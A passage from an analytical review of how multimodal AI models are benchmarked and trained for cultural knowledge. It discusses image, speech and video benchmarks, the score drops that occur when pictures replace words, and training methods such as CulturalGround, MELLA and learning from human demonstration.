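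Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that models are much better at visual perception than at interpretation. However, by the annotators' count, the experts' own critiques also cover a smaller share of the points in the later layers, with at least 93% in the first two and between 70% and 89% in the rest. Some of the models' drop may therefore reflect how people generally write about art.

Searching for keywords can also reward empty phrases. GPT-4o wrote twice that a Song dynasty landscape embodied "spirit resonance", a central idea in Chinese aesthetics, without describing what in the painting showed it. In a separate experiment on Chinese and Western art, GPT-4o covered 99.8% of the points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered all of them. Yu and colleagues attribute this to their more complete word lists for these two traditions. If they are right, the lower scores on other traditions may be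 largely due to the word lists. Coverage near 100% also leaves no room for a gap between layers. Yu and colleagues call the measure a rough check and warn against using it to rank models.

The best score on NormViz is a little more than twice the score expected from guessing. Models recognised approved behaviour more reliably than offensive behaviour, and did worst on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Only 7% of the pairs came from a search of real photographs. The top models did worse on these than on the generated pictures, so they might do even worse on tourists' photos.

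These results don't show whether the benchmarks are still hard at the end of 2026, because companies have since released much stronger models. The papers on MINERVA-Cultural and VULCA-Bench only report results for models from 2025 or earlier, and the best commercial models on NormViz were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Dadas and colleagues tested several generations of the same model family on PUMA, which gives some idea of how fast models are improving. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on MINERVA-Cultural, scored 69%, ten points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between the two models, scores rose from 65% to 91% on questions about speech, but only from 45% to 56% on music and other sounds.

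Newer models don't always do better. On NormViz, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored 19.6%, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 23.0%.

### Senses and activities that are missing

| What a model has to perceive or do | Where the four benchmarks test it |
|---|---|
| Still pictures | PUMA, VULCA-Bench, NormViz |
| Moving pictures | MINERVA-Cultural |
| Speech | MINERVA-Cultural, PUMA |
| Music and other sounds | 100 questions in PUMA, and soundtracks in MINERVA-Cultural |
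| Gesture | Mainly still pictures in NormViz |
| Taste, smell and touch | Nowhere |
| Carrying out an activity | Nowhere |

None of the four benchmarks covers taste, smell or touch, and the earlier ones that their builders review deal with text, images, speech and video. Yadav and colleagues mention two food datasets that include taste, but only as a written label. A model that had to say whether a pot of ceebu jën was about to burn would get a photograph, or at best a video with sound. Today's models can't take smell as input, but benchmark builders could ask about it in words, as researchers have done with ratings of English words.

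The four benchmarks hardly test music in its own right. PUMA puts it in the same 100-question category as animal noises and machinery, and Dadas and colleagues don't report a separate score for it. None of the four includes anything like the tapping experiment in which people from 39 groups drifted towards different rhythms.

Yadav and colleagues note that tests of gesture are also rare. They give the example of a circle made with thumb and forefinger, which means "OK" in the United States but is deeply offensive in Turkey and Brazil. NormViz includes greetings and body language, but a still picture can't show how long a bow lasts or who bowed first.

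The choice of activities is also biased towards special occasions. MINERVA-Cultural's six subjects include festivals, rituals and tourism, but not work or childcare. Yet the Mayan children in Rogoff's research learned much of what they knew by watching adults work and joining in.

### Facts, proxies and pictures

AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 cultural benchmarks and found that most of the prominent ones treat culture as a set of facts to recall or attitudes to survey. Anthropologists study it instead as something people do, argue over and change. The paper lists six recurring faults:

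- Much of the material comes from websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male.
- Many builders equate countries with cultures.
- A few annotators stand in for a whole group.
- Rating scales replace moral reasoning.
- Builders assume agreement where people disagree.
- Questions leave out the situation in which a norm applies.

AlKhamissi and colleagues exclude image benchmarks such as CVQA, which they think need a separate analysis, but several of the faults they find in other benchmarks also appear in multimodal ones. NormViz decides what is offensive in a country by a majority of three people, and Dadas and colleagues acknowledge that PUMA's annotators were similar in age and experience. The criticism that benchmarks lack context applies less to MINERVA-Cultural, because a long film of a festival shows who is present, what came before and how people react.

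In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that the underlying problem is the lack of any theory to explain why nationality, food or etiquette should stand for culture. They counted the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Forty per cent said they covered too few cultures, 37% said their proxy was a limited or coarse measure of culture, and 12% said their data could not keep up with change. Researchers evidently need more than awareness of these faults to fix them, since so many papers report the same ones.

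Zhou and colleagues recommend a theory from sociolinguistics about indexicality, the way a word or habit points to a social identity. Someone who says "pop" for a fizzy drink may reveal, without meaning to, that they come from the American Midwest. A web page that says Midwesterners call it "pop" instead records what people believe about Midwesterners. Zhou and colleagues argue that datasets of such statements can teach a model only stereotypes, and that they leave out whatever nobody thinks to comment on.

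"Only" is too strong, since a stereotype can be accurate, as this one is. But the second part of the argument is a serious problem for NormViz, which starts with norms already stated. MINERVA-Cultural partly avoids this problem, because people in a video may do things that neither they nor the person filming would think to mention.

Yadav and colleagues argue more specifically that people who test models on images have ignored the scholars who study how images carry meaning. Their example is a photograph in CVQA of a rice cake from the Philippines. CVQA's questions ask what the cake is called and when people usually sell it. They would also ask whether people eat the items on the plate together, whether the cake has religious significance, who usually makes it, and whether it comes from a home, a street stall or a factory. Yadav and colleagues would also let members of a community choose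 the pictures and decide what matters in them.

Questions like these might go as far as asking who cooked a bowl of ceebu jën and for whom. Most of them still have answers that would fit in an encyclopedia, so a benchmark that added them would cover more facts but would still be a test of factual knowledge. Yadav and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is also unclear whether models that can name the cake would fail the other questions. VULCA-Bench comes closest to trying their approach, and its layers draw on the art historian Erwin Panofsky, whose method they also recommend. Its critiques are difficult to score, which shows why other benchmark builders prefer to ask for facts such as the name of the cake.

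Benchmark builders can reply that a test needs answers someone can mark. Yerukola and colleagues accept that cultures cross borders but defend countries as a practical starting point, since people in one country share some history and experience. Dadas and colleagues accept that their fixed rules exclude open-ended questions, but the rules give results that others can reproduce cheaply. Whichever theory of culture is right, a model that approves a plate with four fish gives bad advice to someone buying a present in Japan.

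Zhou and colleagues come close to agreeing when they suggest that much of this research should aim for localisation, which means making a particular product work for particular users. For instance, a shopping assistant should not buy food that breaks its user's religious rules. A benchmark for that assistant would need a good list of those rules, but not a general theory of culture. This is a strong argument for using benchmarks to find faults, but it doesn't justify interpreting a score of 80% as knowledge of 80% of a culture.

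### Answering questions and taking part

These benchmarks can include a custom only if people have filmed, photographed, recorded or described it, and if the benchmark's builders can settle on one answer to each question about it. A high score would show that a model recognises such material and, in MINERVA-Cultural, that it can combine evidence from a long video. Even the human score of 95% doesn't measure participation in a culture, because the people who took the test could look up anything unfamiliar.

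Taking part in a practice requires abilities that NormViz doesn't test. The benchmark names the country and asks whether the behaviour is acceptable, which already indicates that there may be something to notice. A guest eating from a shared bowl in Dakar has to remember, without a prompt, to keep her knee down while she eats and talks. She also has to notice if the others go quiet, and decide whether to apologise or carry on. A model could correctly label a picture of a raised knee as inappropriate without being able to do any of this. Models show a similar gap between rating how strongly words relate to the senses and producing associations of their own.

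AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend watching how models behave in simulated situations where norms conflict and other participants react. This would come closer to testing participation, because the model would have to notice the conflict itself and deal with the consequences of its answer. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as behaving well, and people from different cultures may disagree about that.

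## The same cultural question asked in words and in pictures

A model that can't name the dish in a photograph may never have learned about the dish, or may have learned about it but fail to recognise it. A benchmark that uses only the photograph gives a low score in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers ask the same question in words and in pictures, keeping the country, the fact and the correct answer the same. If the model gets the text version right and the picture version wrong, a lack of knowledge can't explain the error.

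The text-to-image drop is the fall in a model's score when pictures replace words. Cross-modal consistency is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in both forms. Researchers need both measures because a model could score 60% with words and 60% with pictures while getting different questions right.

The comparison is fair only if the words and pictures carry the same information, which is hard to arrange. The word "oboe" gives the instrument's name but not its appearance, and a photograph does the reverse.

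### Opinions turned into pictures

*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to questions from the World Values Survey. It keeps only the two ends of each answer scale, such as agreeing or disagreeing that people have a duty to society to have children. In the text version, a model receives a country, a question and the two answers, and picks the answer closer to the typical view in that country. In the picture version, a picture replaces each answer. The correct choice is the one nearer to the country's average survey response.

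One AI model planned a scene for each question, and an image generator drew it in a comic style. The system then edited the drawing into two versions that differed mainly in the details expressing the answer. For a question about how much control people feel they have over their lives, one picture shows a person on a tilted boat turning a useless wheel, and the other shows the person steering through the waves. Another model checked for giveaways such as writing or flags. After human review, 224 of 290 questions remained, each with two alternative pairs of pictures.

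Six models answered cultural questions about 13 countries, including Brazil, Germany, Kenya and Japan. Their average score fell from 72.8% with words to 62.6% with pictures. Guessing would get half the questions right, so the models lost almost half of their advantage over guessing. An appendix gives the average drop as 12 points instead of ten, and every model did worse with pictures for every country.

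To check whether the models had misread the drawings, Wang and colleagues showed each model both pictures and both written answers, without naming a country, and asked which picture went with which answer. The models answered 86.5% of these questions correctly. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions on which a model had matched the pictures correctly.

| Model | Words, all questions | Pictures, all questions | Words, matched questions | Pictures, matched questions |
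|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 70.2% | 79.9% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 72.7% | 62.3% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72.8% | 59.9% | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5% | 59.8% | 68.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.9% | 56.7% | 69.9% | 59.3% |
| Average | 72.8% | 62.6% | 72.6% | 64.9% |

Even when models can tell which picture is which, their scores still drop by nearly eight points on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining what they see with what they know about a country. This conclusion fits the two best models less well. Gemini's drop halves on the matched questions, and GPT-5.4 mini's shrinks from almost six points to two, so a large part of their trouble was reading the pictures.

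The check is also easier than the test it is supposed to explain, because the model only has to pair two pictures with two written answers, not work out the answers from the pictures alone. A model that guesses will match half the pairs correctly, so some of the "matched" questions are lucky guesses. If the models had written down what each picture meant before choosing, it would be clearer whether they misread the picture or failed to apply what they knew.

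The models changed their answers on 22% to 39% of items when pictures replaced words, and went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Countries with evenly divided opinions explain little of this, since models changed 33% of their answers where the survey average was closest to the middle and 30% where it was furthest away.

### Whether a picture can stand for an opinion

One example asks whether a wife earning more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems. When asked in words, Gemma predicted that Brazilians would disagree. But when given pictures of a tense couple and a relaxed couple, it chose the tense couple for Brazil.

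Wang and colleagues present this as a different answer to the same question, but the pictures arguably changed the question. The survey question is about couples in general, while each picture shows one couple on one occasion. A Brazilian could think that most such couples get on well and still find the tense scene familiar. Gemma may have chosen between the scenes by how typical each was of Brazil, which is a reasonable way to read the task.

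Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can capture an abstract value only partly, and they accepted a pair even if one of its pictures only partly fitted the answer. They also used the same pictures for all 13 countries, which keeps the comparison fair but assumes that a scene means the same thing everywhere. One pair shows family responsibility through whether a child does chores such as feeding the dog, which would mean less where few families keep pets. The four people who rated a sample of the pictures came from China and Germany.

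ValueGround has no human score either. If Mexicans and Nigerians also found the drawings ambiguous, part of the drop would come from the drawings rather than the models. Geertz's example of the wink suggests they might, since a picture of a movement doesn't include the code that gives it meaning. So ValueGround gives good evidence that models' answers about values depend on how a question presents the choices, but weaker evidence that models fail to recognize values that people would recognize in the drawings.

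In *Beyond Words*, Yadav, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used pictures to replace the country's name instead of the answers. They gave three models from LLaVA, an older family of vision-language models, either a country's name or a photograph of something from that country, such as food or a landmark. They chose photographs whose country LLaVA could identify. The models then answered World Values Survey questions in writing, and the researchers scored from 0 to 1 how closely the answers matched those of real respondents.

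For all ten countries and all three models, the photograph and the name gave average scores within 0.03 of each other, but the differences varied widely by topic. With photographs of China, for example, the smallest model's score rose by 44% on social values and fell by 31% on gender. Overall, models seem to identify a country about as well from a recognisable photograph as from its name, though the attitudes of its people, such as their views on working wives, are much harder to show in a picture.

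### When a picture gives more away

Pictures raised scores in a study of everyday facts. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, started from an existing set of written questions about food, sport, family life and similar topics in 16 regions. They kept 313 question templates whose answers an artist could draw, and put each fact into three forms with four options:

- The original form names a region and asks, for instance, what people eat there.
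- The reworded form names the food and asks which region it belongs to.
- The picture form shows the food, calls it only "this food", and asks for the region.

Twelve models averaged 54.0% on the original form, 52.0% on the reworded form and 69.8% on the picture form. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 63% on the reworded form and 92% on the picture form.

The pictures probably contained extra clues. People eat rice pudding in many places, so it is hard to tell the region from the name alone. The image generator received the name of the region as well as the food, so it could have added local dishes, clothes or furniture. Tan and colleagues checked a sample against real photographs and found that the models did about equally well with both. The clues are therefore not unique to generated pictures. A real photograph of a pudding usually shows a table and a room too, which may also hint at the region.

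The gains were also uneven. Scores for the United States rose only from 77% to 81%, while those for Ethiopia rose from 37% to 65%. Tan and colleagues suspect that when models can't identify where something comes from, they tend to name a well-documented region. This would produce correct answers for the United States with or without a picture, while a picture of Ethiopian food would make the model less likely to default to such a region.

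On average, the models got the same fact right in both the reworded form and the picture form only 42.19% of the time. GPT-4o did best, with 60.83%. A model can't get both forms right more often than it gets the harder one right, so the average could be at most about 52%, and these figures are less poor than they look. If success in one form were independent of success in the other, multiplying each model's two scores would give an average of about 37%. The actual average is about a third of the way from 37% to 52%. Getting a fact right in words therefore makes a model only a little more likely to get it right in a picture.

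Sound can give away extra information in the same way. In *MMA-ASIA*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about eight Asian countries in writing, with pictures and as speech. When the questions were spoken in English, a Qwen model did better with a local accent than with a neutral one for six of the eight countries, and Gemini did better for five. Zheng and colleagues think the accent helps the model identify which country the question is about.

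### When the name is missing

The nadaswaram is a wooden wind instrument with a flaring bell. A model might correctly answer which region's musicians play it at weddings when the question names it, but fail when the question shows a photograph and asks about "this wind instrument". Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared these two forms of question in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. They used Wikipedia to write questions about 1,090 foods, instruments, festivals and other items from 14 regions, with 3,216 photographs. The table shows five of the 11 models they tested.

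| Model | Describes the item from its name | Names the item in a photograph | Answers factual questions that name the item | Answers the same questions with a photograph instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4% | 36.3% | 47.1% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2% | 31.9% | 31.1% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 43.1% | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 44.6% | 67.7% | 40.2% |

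Replacing the name with a photograph lowered all 11 models' scores on the factual questions, by between about 8 and 28 points. GPT-5.2, the best model, had the largest drop. It also wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded any it could answer without the photograph, which may exaggerate its drop somewhat.

Larger models improved much more at describing items than at recognising them. The largest Gemma model scored 29 points higher than the smallest on descriptions but only 11 points higher on photographs. For Qwen, the gains were 21 points on descriptions and less than two on photographs. This might be because larger models can store more of the text they are trained on, but their training data still includes few labelled photographs of items such as the nadaswaram. Companies have released stronger models since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but judging by these figures, size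 alone would not have closed the gap.

Failure to recognise the items is enough to explain most of the drop. GPT-5.2 scored 45% at naming what was in the photographs and 40% on factual questions about them, so there is little sign that it recognised items but failed to answer questions about them. Some of its correct answers may have come from other clues, such as a musician's clothes.

The octopus on the telegraph cable would have had the same trouble recognizing a coconut, and people can have it too. Someone in Norway who has read about the nadaswaram could easily fail to pick one out from a row of wind instruments, but we would still count what she learned from reading as knowledge.

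### Taking the picture away

A picture can also interfere with reasoning after a model has recognised what it shows. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a model correctly identified a statue of Guan Yu, a Chinese general whom many people worship as a god, but then made several false statements and chose the wrong answer. When the researchers removed the picture and let the model continue from its own description, it made no false statements and answered correctly.

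They repeated this with 50 questions that the model had answered correctly in words but incorrectly with a picture, making false statements along the way. Without the picture, the model got 19 of them right, though it might have got some of those right on a second attempt with the picture still there. It still got the other 31 wrong, in some cases perhaps because the description had left out an important detail. In another of the paper's examples, a model focused mainly on the man the question referred to and missed such a detail, a dog in the corner that would have identified him as the god Erlang Shen.

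In most cases, the models Zheng and colleagues tested gave the same answer across different forms of a question less than about two-thirds of the time. The researchers report that models did best on written questions, then pictures, then speech. This ranking is less informative because the written questions were a separate set that the researchers thought unsuitable for pictures.

Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, removed pictures for a different purpose. They used sets of images that show the same person in different settings, such as a church or a mosque, different countries, or a poor or rich home. The models had to list the person's moral, ethical and political values. Another model sorted these values into categories, and the researchers checked whether the settings ranked in the same order as in surveys of real people.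 For example, if one religious group values loyalty more than another, the models should attribute more loyalty to people shown in that group's place of worship. The researchers use this comparison to audit models, and do not recommend guessing anybody's values from a photograph.

They then repeated the test with a sentence describing the setting in place of the image. The table shows the correlation with surveys for the four models that gave usable answers. Results with images come before the slash, and results without them come after.

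| What varied, and the survey | Gemma 3 | LLaVA 1.6 | Molmo | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social class, World Values Survey | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.06 / −0.16 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.33 / −0.02 |
| Religion, World Values Survey | −0.18 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.41 / 0.04 |
| Nationality, World Values Survey | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.06 | −0.03 / 0.06 |
| Nationality, Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.06 | −0.07 / 0.17 |

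Howard and colleagues conclude that images matter for religion and social class, while nationality is conveyed mainly through text. The social class result is the most consistent, since all four models did better with the image. A photograph of a home shows much more about how somebody lives than the words "low income" do. The religion result comes almost entirely from Qwen. For nationality, three of the four models did better without the image on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but two did much better with it on the World Values Survey, so the conclusion about nationality depends on which survey one trusts.

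All these comparisons are rough. There were only three income levels to rank, and the version without images collected nine answers per setting from each model, compared with 4.8 million answers in the main study.

Images also made one of the models' errors worse. The models tended to attribute more respect for authority to people in richer homes, while the survey showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. The average correlation for this category was −0.18 without images and −0.54 with them. The survey averages for the lowest and highest income groups are the same to two decimal places, so the models' error was mostly to predict a difference between rich and poor where respondents reported almost none.

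### One concept or two

These results conflict less than they appear to. Pictures helped where they showed a place or a way of life that the words barely described, as in the questions about food and the images of people's homes. They hurt where the model had to work out for itself something the words had stated, such as the name of an instrument or an opinion about marriage. The Guan Yu example shows that a picture can also hurt when the model has already worked out what it needs.

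It is harder to say whether a model has one concept of the nadaswaram, which it can reach through a word or a photograph, or two weakly connected concepts. Nikandrou and colleagues call textual and visual knowledge "largely decoupled", because the correlation between being able to describe an item and recognising it was only 0.16 to 0.37. But the two are still connected, though far from reliably. GPT-5.2 recognised 41% of the items it could describe and only 19% of those it could not. Its correlation is low partly because it could describe nine items in ten, which leaves few failures for comparison.

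A better test is whether a model can use what it learns from pictures to answer other questions. Nikandrou and colleagues altered three models to correctly name an item they had failed to recognise, which nearly always worked for the photograph used. They then asked other questions about the item, some with the photograph and some in words alone. The models had learned very little beyond the label for the photograph. In a sample of these other questions, at most 23% of the answers changed, and roughly as many got worse as got better.

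That could be due to the editing methods, since edits to written facts don't always carry over to related questions either. Nikandrou and colleagues mention another possible explanation. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and earlier research suggests that it may identify what is in a picture only after the layers that retrieve facts. In that case the model would have one body of knowledge but would identify the picture too late to retrieve the relevant facts. This would explain only the failures with photographs, because text-only questions don't require the model to identify a picture.

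Two records of something can belong to a single concept. Sighted people seem to store a strawberry's colour in two regions of the brain, yet they easily connect the word with the fruit. Someone who reads that strawberries are not true berries can repeat the fact the next time she sees one. The models in these studies often can't apply what they know from text to a picture of a less familiar food. A visitor to Dakar who types "ceebu jën" will probably get a better answer about the dish than one who sends a photograph of it.

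## Attempts to train cultural knowledge into models

If a model can't connect the name of the nadaswaram with a photograph of it, one remedy is to train it on more labelled photographs. Another is to train it to infer what people care about from what they do, much as children learn by watching lessons meant for others.

Most researchers try to add cultural knowledge by training models on more material. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed over 375 papers on improving how language technology handles culture. By far the most common kind of training was supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of good answers.

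### Questions made from a database

Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, built a training set called CulturalGround from Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose 42 countries and 76 properties, such as where a person was born or studied. They then selected the people, places, foods, objects and institutions that one of these properties links to one of the countries, about 3 million in all.
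2. They downloaded up to three pictures of each from Wikidata and its sister site Wikimedia Commons.
3. A program turned the facts into questions and answers in 39 languages by filling in templates such as "Where was this person born?"
4. Language models rewrote the stiff results to sound natural and added some background to the answers. They had to keep the name out of the question, so that only the picture could reveal it.
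5. Vision-language models discarded questions that did not fit their pictures.

The paper gives the total as 22 million questions with pictures, though its overview diagram puts the number left after filtering at 14 million.

Nyandwi and colleagues used this material to train Pangea, a small, open, multilingual model, and called the result CulturalPangea. Pangea has a vision encoder, which converts a picture into numbers, a language model, and a connector between the two. They trained only the connector and the language model, so CulturalPangea could learn new names and facts for things it could already tell apart, but its encoder did not get better at telling things apart.

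The training mix contained 18 million cultural questions and 5.8 million ordinary examples to keep the model from losing its existing knowledge. The model's scores on two general tests fell by 2% to 3% early in training, then recovered and ended slightly or clearly higher than before.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Pangea | CulturalPangea |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | Questions about pictures from many countries | 56.9 | 59.1 |
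| MaRVL | Reasoning about culturally varied pictures | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| ALM-Bench | Cultural questions in many languages | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| MERLIN | Recognising particular people, places and things | 66.0 | 81.1 |
| MaXM | General questions about pictures | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| M3Exam | School exam questions | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| XM100 | Writing captions | 29.7 | 36.9 |

The average gain is 5.0 points, but only about 2.5 on the first three benchmarks, which test cultural understanding. The largest gain by far is in recognising particular things, the skill the training targeted most directly. On CVQA, Meta's somewhat larger Llama 3.2 11B scored 69.6 without this training, more than ten points ahead of CulturalPangea. None of these benchmarks has each question in both text and image form, so the results don't show whether the text-to-image drop became smaller.

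ALM-Bench also sorts its questions by subject. The heritage score rose from 64.4% to 71.8%, and food and media improved by similar proportions. Festivals and religion hardly improved, with relative gains of 0.7% and 2.1%. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that highly local traditions remain difficult. The source also makes this pattern expected, because a monument or a dish has a name, a photograph and a list of properties, while much of a festival consists of what people do and in what order.

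They also tested 17 languages that were not in CulturalGround. All improved, by an average of 3.3 points, with gains ranging from 0.4 for Filipino to 11.1 for Scots Gaelic. This is good evidence that the training helps with languages it did not use, but weaker evidence that it helps with unfamiliar cultures, because the two languages that gained the most have close relatives in CulturalGround. Scots Gaelic is closely related to Irish, and Assamese, which gained 10.4 points, is closely related to Bengali. Among the languages in CulturalGround, Sinhala gained 15 points and Norwegian lost half a point.

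CulturalGround represents a culture as a collection of named things with properties, sorted by country. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that it covers little about social norms, dialects or implicit values, and that richer countries such as Japan have more pictures and entries. A model could learn to name ceebu jën from its entry, but not how a guest should sit when eating it, because Wikidata has no property for that.

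### Fluent descriptions that miss the point

A model can write good Arabic and still fail to identify what an Arab reader would see in a photograph. *MELLA* (Gao, Fei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a Saudi prince. A model trained to write fluently describes a man in traditional clothing with a red and white headdress, while one trained on local websites identifies him as Prince Abdullah bin Bandar.

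MELLA is a set of 6.8 million images with text in Arabic, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. Gao and colleagues took the images from 24 popular websites in these languages and used two kinds of text to teach two different things:

- For local knowledge, they kept 2.7 million images with their alt text, the short description that a website's author attaches to a picture.
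- For fluency, an AI model described another 4.1 million images in English, mentioning only what was visible, and translation software put the descriptions into the local language.

They fine-tuned two open models, InternVL2 8B and Qwen2-VL 7B, separately for each language, on 80,000 to 140,000 examples. To test local knowledge, a program picked out the distinctive words in the alt text of new images and checked whether the model's description contained them. To test fluency, it compared the model's wording with the translated descriptions. The table shows the results for InternVL2 in Arabic and Czech. Before training, its descriptions contained 2.5% of the distinctive words in Arabic and 1.1% in Czech.

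| Training material | Arabic, distinctive words | Arabic, match in wording | Czech, distinctive words | Czech, match in wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated descriptions only | 3.2% | 37.9 | 1.8% | 15.6 |
| Alt text only | 7.0% | 2.8 | 17.7% | 0.6 |
| Descriptions first, then alt text | 7.0% | 13.7 | 21.1% | 0.5 |
| Both together | 6.3% | 29.8 | 15.6% | 12.2 |

Training on both together lost a little local knowledge but kept most of the fluency. Gao and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn local knowledge from translated text and needs text that local people wrote about the pictures.

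With InternVL2, alt text alone did better than translated descriptions alone in every language except Thai. With Qwen2-VL, translated descriptions did better in four of the eight languages, including Arabic and Czech. The fluency measure also puts alt text at a disadvantage. The translated descriptions are about 18 times as long, so a model that has learned to write short labels will match them badly even if its grammar is perfect.

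Even after training, InternVL2 found fewer than 10% of the distinctive words in every language except Czech, and Qwen2-VL found at most 5%. A perfect score is impossible because some alt text contains words that nobody could guess from the picture, but the models clearly still lacked much of the knowledge that local readers have. The test images also came from the same websites as the training images, although Gao and colleagues found little overlap between the two sets.

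Volunteers compared InternVL2's descriptions before and after training. In Thai, they preferred the trained model 95% of the time, although it had barely improved at finding Thai keywords. In Russian, where it had improved a lot, they preferred the untrained model 69% of the time. So the volunteers were probably judging something other than local knowledge, such as how well the text read.

In MELLA, Gao and colleagues use Geertz's term "thick description" for the local knowledge in alt text. Alt text can supply a prince's name, for example, which is useful to know but is only a label and isn't thick in Geertz's sense. MELLA simplifies cultural knowledge to the ability to name what locals would name.

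### Working out what people value from what they do

People often act on values they have never written down, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover those values from their actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what earns a reward, and the program finds actions that collect as much reward as possible. The inverse method starts with people's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them.

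Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied this to altruism. They recruited 300 people in the United States (110 identified as Latino and 190 as White) to play an online cooking game. Two cooks work in adjoining kitchens, and each soup takes three onions. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the one on the right has to walk much further. The left-hand cook can leave an onion on a shared counter for the other, but this takes time from a 60-second round. In the first round, each participant played on the left, and the other cook kept asking for help. Participants didn't know that this cook was a program.

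Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered and White participants 0.14. To turn this into values, the researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. They described every moment of play with 18 numbers, such as whether the other cook had an onion. The program then repeated four steps:

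1. Guess how much reward each situation gives.
2. Train an agent to collect as much of that reward as it can.
3. Check which situations the agent gets into more or less often than the human players did.
4. Adjust the rewards to reduce the difference.

The agent trained on Latino players valued an onion in the other cook's hands at 0.27 times as much as one in its own pot, compared with 0.08 times for the agent trained on White players. Without further training, the first agent also valued sharing more than the second in six kitchens with new layouts, where an agent that had only memorised the players' moves would have had trouble.

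*Culturally-attuned AI* also reports a test in a different game, in which an agent with a regular income can give money to a poorer one. The researchers manually specified that money should count as onions had. The agent trained on Latino players gave more often, but this follows almost directly from its larger reward for the other player having something. No people played the money game, so it is unknown whether the two groups would differ in the same way. The researchers cite a finding that Maasai men play a standard trust game differently when it is presented as a local form of gift-giving, which is a good reason to doubt that the same number applies to both onions and money.

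It is also unclear how much of the difference is cultural. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers say gender and political leaning may also have influenced sharing. The gap between the groups was less than half the typical spread within either group, and it was statistically significant only in the first round. Participants whom the program helped in the second round shared about twice as much in the third. An agent that has learned one fixed value for each group can't represent this effect of a single minute of help.

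To teach language models through social behaviour, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had models act out social scenes adapted to different cultures, then fine-tuned models on the conversations. The fine-tuned models' answers moved closer to those of real respondents in the World Values Survey. But models generated the behaviour in these scenes, so it can only have contained customs that some model had already learned, presumably from text.

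### Copying a demonstrator

The cooking agents needed thousands of recorded sequences before they could act, whereas a newcomer at a meal has to learn from one or two examples during the meal. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, built agents at Google DeepMind that can learn in a similar way in a simulated landscape.

The landscape contains several coloured spheres, and an agent earns a point for each one it enters in the right order. The order changes every time and nobody tells the agent what it is. With five spheres, a random guess is right one time in 12. A second player, the expert, knows the order, so the agent can learn it by watching.

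During training, the expert was a simple program that came and went at random, which encouraged the agent to remember the route instead of just following. The agent also had a memory and had to predict where the expert was, which focused its attention on the expert. When the researchers removed the memory, the expert or the prediction task, the agent scored nothing. They also made the landscape gradually harder as the agent improved.

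To measure what the agent learned from the expert, they compared its scores when the expert stayed throughout, left halfway or never came:

transmission = ½ × (score with expert throughout − score alone) ÷ expert's score + ½ × (score when expert leaves halfway − score alone) ÷ expert's score

Suppose the expert scores 100 and the agent scores 0 on its own. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing scores 100 if the expert stays and 50 if the expert leaves halfway, so its result is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 100 both times, so its result is 1.

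The trained agents kept following the correct order long after the expert had left, in landscapes they had never seen. Each order can be followed in two directions, and in 1,000 trials the agents always chose the direction they had been shown. They could also learn from a human player. They did all this within one session, without any change to their networks' connections.

The agents copied mistakes just as faithfully. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, they kept repeating it after the expert had gone, even though they lost points by doing so. This looks like over-imitation in children, but the agents did it simply because they had hardly ever encountered an expert who was wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training them with both good and bad experts so that they learn whom to copy.

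These agents learned a route between spheres, or perhaps the order of the spheres, since the results are consistent with both. The experiment involved no group, no customs and no one the agents could offend, and the only human demonstrator was a member of the research team. The study shows that a program can learn how to learn from a demonstrator, but it didn't test whether such a program could learn anything that differs between cultures.

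### What a camera on the head records

All of these methods changed how a model behaved in some test. Using video filmed by a group's members to teach a model their everyday practices would combine the two approaches, but this is still a proposal.

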